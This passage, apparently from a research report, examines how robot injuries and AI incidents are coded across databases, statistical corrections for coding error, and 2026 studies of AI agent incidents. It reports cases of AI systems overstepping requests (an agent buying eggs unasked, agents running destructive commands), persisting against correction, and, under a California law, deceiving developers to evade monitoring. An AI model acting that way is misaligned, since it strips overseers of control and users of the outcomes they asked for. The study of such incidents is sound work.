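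The 61 came from the same census, according to ISHN's *NIOSH announces new robotics research center* (2017), a trade magazine report, so a different data source doesn't explain the difference between the two figures. NIOSH's announcement gives no method or definition of a robot, and Layne doesn't mention the earlier figure, so neither explains it.

The two counts may have used different definitions of a robot. Layne notes that no unambiguous definition exists, and quotes a description from the NIOSH centre that covers machines able to "do everything from drive cars to perform surgery". ISO's definition is narrower and requires a mechanism that is programmable in two or more axes and has "a degree of autonomy" (Hearl, Murashov and colleagues, 2021, *Robotics in the Workplace*). Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues (2019), in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety*, describe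 a demolition robot that pinned its operator against a wall after the operator bumped the remote control. A keyword search would find that case, but a machine that moves only by remote control probably isn't a robot under ISO's definition. Twenty such decisions about what to include would be enough to explain the gap between the counts.

The earlier researchers may also have reviewed their hits less strictly. Or they may have used a longer list of keywords, in which case 61 could be the better figure. Comparing the two lists case by case could settle this, but the bureau restricts access to the files. Its disclosure rules prevented Layne from reporting the type of robot in 13 of the deaths.

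Robot deaths are rare by either count. The two counts work out at 1.6 and 2.5 deaths a year, while LexisNexis (2015) puts US deaths from machines of all kinds at about 770 a year. Carr (2023), in *Robotics research in other industries*, cites the 41 deaths under the heading that traditional robots have a good safety record, but assessing that record would also require the number of people working near robots. The choice of count matters much more for a question such as which robots kill people during maintenance, because 20 extra cases could change the answer.

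### Compensation claims and severe injuries

Injuries are far more common than deaths, but reports of them are often shorter. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, worked from narratives of one to three sentences. Their keywords included "manipulator" and "effector", which Layne had not used, and misspellings such as "robto" and "autonomuos".

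The search returned 2,399 claims. Three reviewers independently rated each one on a five-point scale, from "definitely robot-related" to "definitely not robot-related". They accepted claims that all three placed in the top two categories, excluded those rated in the bottom two, and discussed the uncertain ones until they agreed. That left 1,076 claims, or 44.9% of the hits. Suresh and colleagues do not report how often the reviewers agreed before discussion, so it is hard to judge whether three other people would have accepted the same claims.

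The label "robot-related" is broad here and covers 202 claims in which the robot had no power at the time. The 222 claims for overexertion and similar injuries include workers who strained themselves lifting robot parts. A robot without power cannot act autonomously, so anyone calculating autonomy failures as a share of robot injuries must first decide whether to include such claims in the total.

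The reviewers also coded how each robot worked with people, as "collaborative", "autonomous/automatic" or "undetermined", and put 34 claims in the "autonomous/automatic" category. That category would include both a vehicle that follows magnetic tape and a robot whose learned policy picks its own route. The study therefore cannot show how many of the 34 robots were capable of an autonomy failure, or separate such failures from machine faults. Splitting the category would help only a little, because the codes would still describe the kind of robot rather than what failed.

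In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) looked for nonfatal injuries more serious than a bruise by searching the severe injury reports that employers send to OSHA. They identified 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots and caused 66 injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and caused 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet. OSHA received 70,206 severe injury reports from 2015 to 2021, so roughly one in a thousand concerned a robot. Those reports cover only about half the US workforce.

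The robot was mobile in 30% of the OSHA accidents, 17% of the deaths in Layne's study and 6% of the Ohio claims. Some of the difference may be real, since the three studies cover different years and severities, and Ohio's fund leaves out most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves. But each team made its own decisions about what counted as a robot, and without a shared code nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from those decisions.

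### Correcting a count for coding errors

Suppose an AI database holds 2,000 incidents, of which 100 (5%) are autonomy failures. Coders correctly flag 80 of these, but they also wrongly flag 5% of the other 1,900 incidents, which adds 95. The database then lists 175 autonomy failures, or 8.75% of all incidents, but only 80 of them (46%) are real. As in the earlier example based on hospital codes, false flags outnumber true ones because the cause is rare.

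These coders have a sensitivity of 80%, the share of true cases that they flag, and a specificity of 95%, the share of other cases that they correctly leave alone. If $p$ is the true share of autonomy failures, the recorded share $q$ is

$$q = p \times Se + (1-p)(1-Sp) = 0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0875$$

An analyst who knows the sensitivity $Se$ and the specificity $Sp$ can solve this for $p$. Epidemiologists call the result the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

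$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1} = \frac{0.0875 + 0.95 - 1}{0.80 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.0375}{0.75} = 0.05$$

This recovers the true 5%, but it corrects only the total. The 95 wrong flags are still in the database.

The formula gives no answer if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1. For example, if coders flagged 5% of autonomy failures and 5% of everything else, the recorded share would be 5% whatever the true share was. Coders who had to guess from narratives with no relevant facts would produce roughly this result. The formula can also give an impossible answer. With the original error rates, it would correct a recorded share of 3% to minus 2.7%, which means the error rates are wrong or the sample is too small.

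For a rare cause, the corrected share depends heavily on specificity. Suppose the analyst measures specificity by checking 200 incidents known not to be autonomy failures, and finds that coders wrongly flagged 10. The observed rate of false flags is 5%, but with a sample of that size the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 9%. The corrected share of autonomy failures would be 7.5% if the real rate is 3%, but below zero if it is 9%. Uncertainty about sensitivity affects the result much less. A sensitivity of 70% would give a corrected share of 5.8%, and 90% would give 4.4%.

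The error rates must also match the period of the records being corrected. Layne's narratives became much more informative after 2004, and AI incident reports may improve too. Suppose better reports raise coders' sensitivity from 50% to 80% while the true share stays at 5%. The recorded share would then rise from 7.25% to 8.75%. An analyst who corrected both figures using the later sensitivity would get 3% and then 5%, and would wrongly report that the true share had risen by two thirds.

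The robot studies don't supply the rates the formula needs. In Ohio, the reviewers accepted 44.9% of the keyword hits, which estimates the search's precision. They did not read the claims the keywords missed, so the search's sensitivity is unknown. Measuring it would require reading a sample of the records the search did not return, and for rare cases the sample has to be very large. At 770 machine deaths a year, Layne's 26 years would include about 20,000. If the keywords had missed 20 robot deaths among them, someone who read 1,000 of the records at random would expect to find one.

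A more serious problem is that sensitivity has to be measured against the true cases. Suppose the true share of autonomy failures is 5%, experts who see only the narratives can recognise half of them, and ordinary coders catch 80% of the ones the experts recognise. The coders' measured sensitivity is 80%, but they find well under half of the real cases. If they also wrongly flag 5% of everything the experts did not recognise, the recorded share is 6.875%, from which the formula gives 2.5%. The calculation is correct, but the result is half the true share because the correction can recover only what the experts would have found.

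### What a later search can recover

Robots were fairly easy to search for because the people who described the accidents had a word for them, but there is no such word for autonomy failures. A search for "malfunctioned" or "moved suddenly" could find candidates, but reviewers would be unable to tell from the text which were autonomy failures.

The Ohio narratives often left out even plainly visible facts. The reviewers could not determine whether the robot was fixed or mobile in 7.0% of claims, whether it was working with people in 21.1%, or whether it had power in 32.7%. A cage, unlike a reward function, is visible to anyone standing nearby, but in 54.8% of claims the reviewers could not tell whether the robot was in one.

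The Ohio team's "undetermined" category is valuable because it separates missing information from a negative finding. Layne counted mentions and found a robotic cell, cage or curtain in 24.4% of the death narratives. That figure is a sound minimum, but a reader could easily conclude that the other robots had no barrier. A database that searched old AI incidents for autonomy failures would invite the same mistake if it left the rest blank, since it would look as if someone had ruled out a goal in those incidents.

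Later researchers can sometimes identify the cause of a robot injury if investigators recorded it. Hearl and colleagues describe a 1987 analysis of 32 robot incidents that attributed 20 to poor workplace design and 13 to human error, and few to sensor or engineering failures. Given those findings, researchers shouldn't treat every old robot injury as a machine fault. Hearl and colleagues, writing for safety professionals, sort robot injuries into hardware failures and systematic failures, meaning mistakes in design or by users. Under this scheme, as under ISO 21448, a policy that took shortcuts because of its reward would count as a design error. Some records don't establish even the broad category. When a robot crushed a contractor at a Volkswagen plant in Germany in 2015, it was unclear whether the robot system or a person had caused the death.

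In one Ohio claim, a worker reached under an automated guided vehicle for a safety switch, and the wheel ran over the worker's hand. The reviewers coded the vehicle as mobile, autonomous, uncaged and powered, which was about all the narrative supported. To learn why the wheel moved, they would have needed the vehicle's logs or an inspection report. While an incident is recent, an AI database could at least record which logs exist and who holds them, so that people who adopt a new code years later know where to look.

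## What AI incident databases and reporting laws ask coders to record

Coders for an AI incident database can start with the cause of an incident because every record already concerns an AI system, whereas anyone counting old robot injuries must first search for the word "robot". In practice, most of the coders' fields cover how closely people supervised the system, what technology it used, or whether somebody intended harm. MIT's scheme has a category for systems that pursue their own goals, but in a set of 988 coded incidents it applied to at most eight.

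### CSET's two versions

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote the first codes that the AI Incident Database adopted. According to the database's *CSETv0* page, coders chose from three kinds of failure within the AI system. "Specification" meant that the system's behaviour did not match what its designer or operator truly wanted. "Robustness" meant that something in its surroundings or inputs made it unsafe, and "assurance" meant that people could not adequately monitor or control it while it ran.

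A coder who knew the facts could have used these categories to separate the warehouse robot's three failures. The stuck relay, which made the stop command useless, is a failure of assurance. Mistaking a crouching worker for a box is a failure of robustness, and training the policy only for speed is a failure of specification. But the categories overlap, since a robot that ignores a stop command also isn't doing what its operator wanted. Specification also covers design errors, such as a hand-written planner that crosses the walkway. CSET's coders applied the specification label to 45 of 100 incidents, probably far more than the number of autonomy failures among them.

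The second version has no such field. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page lists the questions that remain. Coders record whether they can link the technology "directly and clearly" to the harm, and whether anyone developed or deployed the AI to cause it. They describe the system's methods in free text, although according to the instructions they will probably have to enter "unclear". If they can't tell whether a system is AI or follows fixed rules, as would be the case for many driverless forklifts, they enter "maybe".

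They also assign one of three autonomy levels:

- Autonomy1: the system operates with no simultaneous human oversight.
- Autonomy2: the system acts by itself, but a person can observe and override it in real time.
- Autonomy3: the system provides information, and a person decides whether to act on it.

To choose a level, a coder needs to know who was watching the system and how they could intervene. If nobody was supervising the warehouse robot, all three of its failures are Autonomy1. An autonomy failure can also occur at Autonomy3, the lowest degree of independence. If the speed-trained policy only suggested routes to a driver, who followed one across the walkway, the policy would have the same wrong goal, but the coder would record Autonomy3. A count of Autonomy1 incidents would therefore include many machine faults and miss some autonomy failures.

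Two CSET annotators coded each incident independently before a peer review, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page. CSET coded nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped, so the autonomy levels it assigned don't cover the AI agents that became common later.

### "Known" and "potential" causes

The AI Incident Database's scheme for technical causes is called Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF). A system's "goal" in this scheme is the task people deployed it to do. The most common goals on the database's *GMF* page are autonomous driving, with 37 incidents, and face recognition, with 24. For the warehouse robot, a coder would enter something like "moving goods", regardless of what its policy had learned to pursue.

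*A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2023) shows how coders infer a cause from a report with little detail. In its example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them". The coder identifies the task, translation, from the news reports and looks up earlier translation incidents. Those incidents and expert knowledge of translation software suggest how the system worked and why it failed. The coder enters "Distributional Bias" and "Limited Training Data" as causes.

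Inferring a cause from similar earlier incidents is reasonable when a report has no technical detail, but it can carry old judgements into new records. If coders have labelled ten robot collisions as perception errors, someone who looks them up will probably label the next one the same way. The labels "known" and "potential" reduce this risk by recording the coder's confidence: "known" means that the cause almost certainly contributed, and "potential" means that it probably did. In the first 41 incidents, annotators with doctoral-level expertise marked 48.68% of their labels as known and 51.32% as potential. Nobody tested the systems, so both figures reflect only the annotators' confidence.

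"Generalization Failure", the most common known cause with 68 incidents, can cover both a competence error and an autonomy failure. It fits the misread worker, because the camera system's training data included few crouching people. It also fits a robot that learned to keep right when it should have learned to avoid the walkway, which is goal misgeneralisation.

None of the most common labels describes a wrong goal or reward, but coders can add one. Pittaras and McGregor estimate that coding an incident takes three to five minutes when suitable labels exist, and 20 to 30 when coders also have to write new ones.

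### Entity, intent and timing

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks drawn from published documents, has a causal taxonomy with three fields. According to the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, "entity" records whether the source presents AI, a human or something else as the main cause. "Intent" records whether the harm was an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal, and "timing" records whether it arose before or after deployment.

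"Entity: AI" covers any harm that arises from a system's own decisions or actions, including mistakes. The misread worker and the policy trained for speed both qualify. But a coder could enter "human" for either, because people chose the photographs and the reward, and MIT gives poor choice of training data as an example of a human cause. The entry may therefore depend more on how far back the coder traces events than on which failure occurred.

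The definition of intent doesn't specify whose goal matters. If it is the warehouse operator's, the collision was unintentional because the operator did not mean to hurt anyone. If it is the robot's, crossing the walkway was an expected result of pursuing speed but the broken ankle was not, so "unintentional" is still the better answer. "Intentional" fits cases such as a fraudster cloning a voice or a company programming a system to deceive its customers.

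The database's counts show that the codes "AI" and "intentional" do not pick out autonomy failures, even in combination. Of 988 incidents, 699 had the code "AI" and 416 had "intentional". Those figures add up to 1,115, so at least 127 incidents must have had both codes.

MIT also sorts incidents by subject. Its subdomain "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" is the closest match to an autonomy failure in any of these schemes, and the definition mentions both reward hacking (scoring well on a reward without doing what people wanted) and goal misgeneralisation. The domain that includes it has 261 incidents, 253 of them under "lack of capability or robustness". That leaves at most eight for systems pursuing their own goals, so at least 119 of the incidents coded "AI" and "intentional" were about something else. Eight may be too low, because few reports contain evidence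 about a reward, but the "AI" and "intentional" codes together are clearly no substitute for this subdomain.

*RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents in the news, reuses the three fields but allows only two values for each, giving eight causal types. It has no "other" option, so a coder would have to attribute a stuck relay to either the AI or a human.

### How a language model assigns the MIT codes

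*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the first version of the software behind MIT's AI Incident Tracker. The software sent each incident to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model twice. In the first call, the model read the reports, summarised them, listed the harms, and assigned the entity, intent, timing and subdomain. In the second, it rated the severity of each harm from the structured list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings. The software also stored a short justification for every decision.

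Spot checks suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. Severity is easier to check than cause, since a report usually includes the number of people hurt. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that, across all classifications, the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, and it plans to publish an article with the details. Even if that holds, overall agreement is as poor a guide to agreement on a very rare code as it was in the injury studies, and the experts read the same reports as the model.

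The stored justifications could be more useful than the codes for finding autonomy failures. A researcher could search them for words such as "reward" and "objective", then read the reports for each match.

The tracker's best-known figure is that about half of all reported incidents are coded "intentional". That half includes many cases of people using AI to do harm, so it isn't evidence that AI systems often mean to do harm. The most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos, and most incidents in the largest domain, malicious use, are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The MIT AI Risk Repository also reports that the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share attributed to humans. The trend mostly reflects people using AI as a tool, or journalists writing about it more often. The share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness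 fell over the same period, but the number of such failures may not have fallen, because scams made up a growing share of the total.

### The OECD and AIAAIC

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) collected 88 possible fields from four existing systems and reduced them to 29 for the OECD. Only seven are mandatory, including one for how the AI system relates to the incident. For this field, the person reporting can select several answers, including "direct cause", "contributing factor" and "human error". Other answers cover systems that missed a problem they should have caught, people who misused a system or trusted it too much, and breaches of the law.

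"Direct cause" means that the system was the main reason for the incident because of "a malfunction or erroneous output", so it covers both the stuck relay and the misread worker. The speed-trained policy didn't malfunction, and it is debatable whether an output that earned a high reward was erroneous. That case fits better under "human error", which includes systems that work as intended but have unintended results because of mistakes in development. The framework's example of such a mistake is training a model on flawed data, so the misread worker also fits under "human error".

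The optional fields are more promising. Two let a reporter link the incident to the training data or to the model and explain how, which would distinguish a problem with the photographs from a problem with the reward. Another is for steps to reproduce the incident, which could help an investigator test whether the robot still crosses the walkway when crossing is slower. But usually only the developer can fill in these fields, and it may prefer not to.

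The OECD's own monitor, as Perset and colleagues describe it, records the type and severity of harm, the people affected and the industry, but has no field for cause. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups its records into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks. The monitor's definition of an AI system doesn't help to separate the causes either. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines every AI system as working towards "explicit or implicit objectives", so having an objective doesn't distinguish one incident from another.

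AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent repository with a broader scope. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and "causes or potentially causes harm". *Why We Need to Know More*, a 2022 comparison of databases, lists AIAAIC's fields for year, country, sector and operator, which would all have the same values for the robot's three failures.

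The AIAAIC records read like news summaries, which makes them hard to code for technical causes. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three language models to sort 6,639 incidents into 20 risk categories. The 342 AIAAIC incidents mostly concerned matters such as discrimination and deepfakes, and the researchers warn that their counts for those categories are less reliable than their counts for security flaws.

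### What companies have to report by law

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event where the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to harm. This covers the speed-trained robot because it includes "development" and "use". The robot's parts worked as built, so "malfunction" alone might have excluded it. The EU's AI Act also defines a serious incident broadly, as "an incident or malfunctioning" that leads to death, serious harm to health or certain other harms. The Act doesn't define "incident" on its own, so the term could include a robot that did exactly what its training had rewarded.

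These triggers are sensible because nobody has to settle the cause before reporting. Sidhu and colleagues give the EU deadlines as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other cases. That is too little time to retrain a policy and compare its behaviour. But a company may write "malfunctioning" in its report because the law uses that word, and a coder may then record a machine fault.

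The European Commission's reporting template has two open questions about cause, "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?" Companies can leave the root cause for a final report. Sidhu and colleagues caution that open questions without enough guidance may produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows. For autonomy failures, though, an open question is probably better than a list without a suitable option, because a developer could write that the reward was wrong.

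California's SB 53 includes two kinds of AI behaviour in its definition of a "critical safety incident". One is a loss of control of a frontier model (one of the most advanced models) that causes death or injury. This could include an autonomy failure, but also a software bug that blocked the operators' commands.

The other is a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit it. Of the triggers in these laws, this one comes closest to describing an autonomy failure, because deceiving a developer to escape monitoring is a means to an end. It also requires no injury. But it covers only a small part of the problem. It would probably miss a warehouse robot that cuts corners in full view of its developer, because the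 robot deceives nobody and its policy is unlikely to be a frontier model.

New York's RAISE Act originally set thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, but the legislature later amended it to adopt California's definition. The act's reporting duty starts in 2027. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction outside the EU with mandatory AI-specific reporting as of May 2026. Neither state requires public disclosure of the reports, and the EU authorities that receive them have no mandate to combine or publish them. The reports most likely to contain evidence of a goal may therefore never reach the public databases.

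### The same robot under each scheme

The table shows how a coder who knew the true cause would probably code each of the robot's failures under the published definitions, assuming that nobody was supervising the robot.

| Scheme and fields | Stuck relay | Worker misread as a box | Policy trained for speed | Identical codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, first version: type of failure | Assurance | Robustness | Specification | None |
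| CSET, second version: autonomy, link to harm, intended harm | Autonomy1, yes, no | Autonomy1, yes, no | Autonomy1, yes, no | **All three** |
| GMF: technical failure | A label for a failed part | Generalization Failure | A label for a wrong reward | None, if coders add labels where needed |
| MIT: entity, intent, timing | Other, unintentional, post-deployment | AI, unintentional, post-deployment | AI, unintentional, post-deployment | **Misread worker and speed policy** |
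| MIT: subdomain | Lack of capability or robustness | Lack of capability or robustness | AI pursuing its own goals | **Relay and misread worker** |
| OECD framework: relation to the incident | Direct cause | Direct cause, human error | Human error, possibly direct cause | **Misread worker and speed policy**, if the reporter selects both answers |
| OECD monitor: harm type, severity, industry | Physical, injury, warehousing | Physical, injury, warehousing | Physical, injury, warehousing | **All three** |
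| AIAAIC, 2022 fields: year, country, sector, operator | Same entries | Same entries | Same entries | **All three** |

A well-informed coder could separate all three failures using MIT's entity and subdomain fields together. CSET's first version could separate them with a single field, which CSET later dropped. Missing codes are only part of the problem, because coders also need enough detail in the report to choose between codes. If the report says only that a robot hit a worker, the MIT codes would probably be "AI", "unintentional", "post-deployment" and "lack of capability or robustness" whichever failure had occurred.

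The AI Incident Database's general tags wouldn't separate them either. Atherton and McGregor suggest that editors think of incidents in terms of misuse, failure and security, and all three collisions are failures. Editors can also apply the tag "AI agent systems", but only with evidence that a system carried out consequential, multi-step actions through tools or delegated authority. Requiring evidence is a good safeguard against marketing language, since many companies call their products agents. But the tag records only the kind of system involved, and an agent can fail because of an ordinary software bug.

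### Several taxonomies or one

The AI Incident Database deliberately keeps the CSET, GMF and MIT schemes side by side. *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, from the database itself, explains that people can have good reasons to classify the same incident differently, so the database offers no single authoritative version. Sidhu and colleagues add that conflicting legal definitions cause trouble because they determine what a company must report, whereas several taxonomies can answer different questions about the same event. For example, a regulator may want to know who was hurt and an engineer what failed.

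Having several schemes also makes it easier to try out a new code. Replacing one set of codes with another can break a statistical series, as the OIICS revisions showed, but a new taxonomy for autonomy failures could be added alongside the old ones without changing their counts. GMF's open labels have a similar advantage, because a fixed list of technologies soon goes out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that coders using a list drawn up before transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now have to put most incidents under "other".

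Figures from different schemes rarely describe the same incidents. Sidhu and colleagues report that none of the database's taxonomies covers all of it, although the MIT tracker, which runs on a separate site, has coded every incident. To find out whether systems that pursue their own goals cause more harm when nobody is watching, a researcher would need MIT's subdomain and CSET's autonomy level for the same incidents. CSET coded nearly 300 incidents, and if the MIT code for such systems applies to eight in every 988, only two or three of those would have it.

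The problem is worse across databases. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) reports that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC are hard to combine because they differ in structure and detail. Specialised collections such as *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) add more schemes. Perset and colleagues argue for agreeing on common fields now because aligning them later would be costly.

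A table that converts one scheme's codes into another's would help only where the categories match. The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) asks that new taxonomies be "mappable" to the main existing ones if possible. But MIT's "AI, unintentional" includes incidents that CSET's first version would have split between robustness and specification, and recovering that split requires going back to the reports. Language models make this much less work, and Mylius gives recoding old datasets under new taxonomies as one of the main reasons to use them. A contributor could define "autonomy failure" and have a model apply the definition to every incident in the database, with "cause unknown" as an option for the many reports that don't contain enough evidence.

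## What happened when researchers coded AI agent incidents

In 2026, several research teams coded what AI agents had done in public incidents. Between them, they coded who acted, who was supervising, what went wrong and, in one study, whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal of its own. They also provided evidence of how well coders can agree on each of these from public reports. None of the teams had a specific code for autonomy failures.

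### Who acted

*The Agent Incident Registry* catalogs 487 events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. The researchers started with 602 candidates from incident databases, security advisories, court records, news reports and other sources, and merged the duplicates. Each record needed a retrievable source and a quotation that established the event. If the source left out a fact, the researchers marked that fact as missing.

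The researchers who coded the incidents gave every record one of four causal roles and separately noted whether anyone had suffered real harm. A successful attack that researchers demonstrated on a live product counted as harm only if it affected a real party.

| Causal role | Records with real harm | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 124 of 380 | 33% |
| AI as target | 29 of 69 | 42% |
| Human acted on output | 31 of 36 | 86% |
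| Elicitation only (someone drew a response from the system) | 0 of 2 | Too few to say |

These roles describe the last consequential step. If a driver follows a route suggested by the policy trained for speed, the role is that of a human acting on output, even though the policy has the wrong goal.

The researchers also recorded how each event came to light. They reserved one class, "safety failure", for events with no adversary. It contains 92 records, 87 of them with real harm. Some involve agents that ran destructive commands or published material without being told to, and others involve physical machines whose controls failed. These records are a sensible place to start looking for autonomy failures because no attacker explains them, but the class would also include all three warehouse collisions.

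Another set of codes comes from OWASP, a software security non-profit that publishes lists of common risks. Its "Rogue Agents" code covers agents that behave harmfully or deceptively outside their intended function or authorised scope. This seems close to an autonomy failure, but the code also covers agents that an adversary is operating.

The researchers flagged 113 of the 487 records, almost a quarter, as debatable on who had acted. When they excluded these, 100 of the 315 remaining records in which an agent acted involved real harm. That is 32%, compared with 33% when the debatable records were included.

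They then reassigned the contested records to push the share as low as possible, and again to push it as high as possible. The original agent-acted group includes 65 contested records, 24 with harm and 41 without. Another 48 contested records sit in the other three roles, and the published percentages imply that about 32 of those involved harm and 16 did not. For the lowest share, all the contested records without harm count as agent-acted and all those with harm do not. For the highest share, it is the other way round:

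$$\text{lowest} = \frac{100}{315 + 41 + 16} \approx 27\% \qquad \text{highest} = \frac{100 + 24 + 32}{315 + 24 + 32} \approx 42\%$$

The right figure is unlikely to be near either end of the range, because the researchers' doubtful calls would have to be wrong mostly in one direction. The range is still 15 points wide, and it reflects only doubt about who acted. Doubt about why the agent acted would widen it further.

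The researchers report no agreement statistic. One curator assigned or settled the first set of labels, and a second person could see those labels while checking all 487 records. A kappa calculated from this check would mostly have measured how often the second person objected, so the researchers were right to omit it. The 27% to 42% range is a reasonable substitute, but it covers only the doubts that someone flagged.

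The researchers also declare a conflict of interest. Their employer sells security products for agents, and they say this bears on which events they collected and how they coded them. They found that InjecAgent, an existing set of 1,054 security tests, contains only cases with an attacker and so misses failures like the 92. Their employer could benefit from that finding, though anyone can check it against InjecAgent's cases. The researchers share their data and coding rules, but a planned corrections process independent of the employer was not yet running when they froze the catalogue.

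### Who was supervising

Coders agreed far more clearly about supervision. For *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, researchers searched the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC for incidents involving agents. Of 950 candidates, they kept the 695 in which something had broken down between an agent and the people using or encountering it. Unlike the researchers who looked for robots in Ohio's compensation claims, they also checked what their search had missed. Of 280 sampled records that the search had not returned, 23 qualified. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, so the 695 are roughly three quarters of the qualifying incidents in the two databases.

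The coders sorted incidents into two bands by the system's autonomy. In the low band, a person takes part in each contribution the system makes, as when someone reads a chatbot's replies one by one. In the high band, the system makes decisions and acts on them, while the person only delegates, approves or watches. Coders chose the band based on the role people actually held when the failure happened. They placed 453 incidents (65%) in the low band and 242 in the high band. Two of them independently coded 139 incidents. Their kappa for the autonomy band was 0.95, or about three disagreements.

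This succeeded partly because the question was coarse. The researchers wanted to record details such as approval requirements and background execution, but reports rarely documented them consistently. As a result, the high band includes both users who approve a plan in advance and users who see only a summary afterwards, although only the first group had a chance to stop anything.

The autonomy code describes how a system was deployed, which makes it reliable but also means it doesn't identify goals. For two hours in February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot kept declaring its love for a journalist who wanted it to go back to ordinary search. This is a low-autonomy incident because he was present for every message, even though persistence under correction is one sign of a goal that an investigator would look for. In a high-autonomy incident, an Australian telecommunications company's software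 bot repeatedly sent out technicians by mistake, even while staff tried to stop it. An ordinary bug could explain the bot's persistence. A researcher who counted high-autonomy incidents as autonomy failures would include the bot and leave out the chatbot.

### Autonomy and how events come to light

*The Agent Incident Registry* codes autonomy at four levels, based on what the system did in the event rather than how its maker advertised it. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, the share with real harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems. Even if autonomy was coded reliably, this increase does not by itself show that autonomy makes agents several times as dangerous.

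Splitting the records by how they came to light removes most of the pattern. The first group below contains attacks in the wild and safety failures, and the second contains research demonstrations and flaws that researchers or vendors disclosed.

| Autonomy in the event | All records | With real harm | Harm among attacks and safety failures | Harm among disclosures and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
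| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Copilot that needs approval | 25 | 8% | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 24% | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 54% | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

At every level of autonomy, attacks and safety failures usually involved harm, while disclosures and demonstrations almost never did. Only 7 of the 83 assistant records are attacks or safety failures, compared with 33 of the 59 records for fully autonomous systems. The rise in the share of records involving harm, from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems, therefore mostly reflects how the events reached the catalogue. Autonomy may well increase the risk of harm, but showing that would require knowing how many systems of each kind people were running, which the catalogue doesn't record.

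### The same failures at both levels

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* codes incidents by failure mode as well as by autonomy band. There are 12 failure modes, and an incident can have several. All 12 appear in both bands. The most common is "boundary violation", in which an agent does more than the user asked. It appears in 170 low-autonomy and 91 high-autonomy incidents. In one low-autonomy incident, a student asked an image generator to make her headshot look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. In one high-autonomy incident, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31.

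This means that a company deploying agents can't eliminate any of the 12 kinds of failure by keeping a person involved at every step, although doing so changes the form a failure takes. It also means that databases need separate fields for autonomy level and failure mode, because coders can't work out one from the other.

This result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers built their 12 modes from a corpus in which two thirds of the incidents were low-autonomy, and defined them broadly enough to cover both bands. They describe the overlap as a property of their taxonomy, not a claim about agents. Some modes also occur mostly in one band. Of the 60 incidents in which nobody had time to intervene, 54 were high-autonomy, while 49 of the 54 involving unhealthy dependence on a system were low-autonomy. Most high-autonomy incidents are also recent, so the comparison is partly between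 older and newer systems.

Kappa for the 12 modes ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, but this doesn't necessarily mean that coders can identify causes reliably, because the modes mostly describe what the user could see, stop or undo. The researchers deliberately based them on observable evidence, not inferred intentions. A coder can tell that Operator exceeded the request without knowing why. Operator may have misunderstood the word "find", which would be a competence error, or learned in training that completed purchases earn reward, which would make the purchase an autonomy failure. "Boundary violation", which had a kappa of 0.89, covers both.

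Coders agreed least about behaviour that drifts over time (kappa 0.74). To apply that code, a coder has to compare what a system did with what it was supposed to do. One example is a Claude agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers talked it into setting prices to zero and giving away stock until the business went broke. The researchers describe this as goal drift, but an agent still trying to make a profit and easily fooled would have left much the same record.

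The two people who measured agreement had also developed the definitions together, over more than 16 rounds of revision. Coders working only from the finished codebook would probably agree less often, as the newcomers did in Portugal's test of accident coding.

### Choosing one failure

Agreement was lower in a study that required a single explanation for each incident. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children, most of them from the OECD's monitor. Coders assigned each incident one failure mode, the mechanism most directly implicated in the harm. If several things went wrong, they chose the one closest to the harm.

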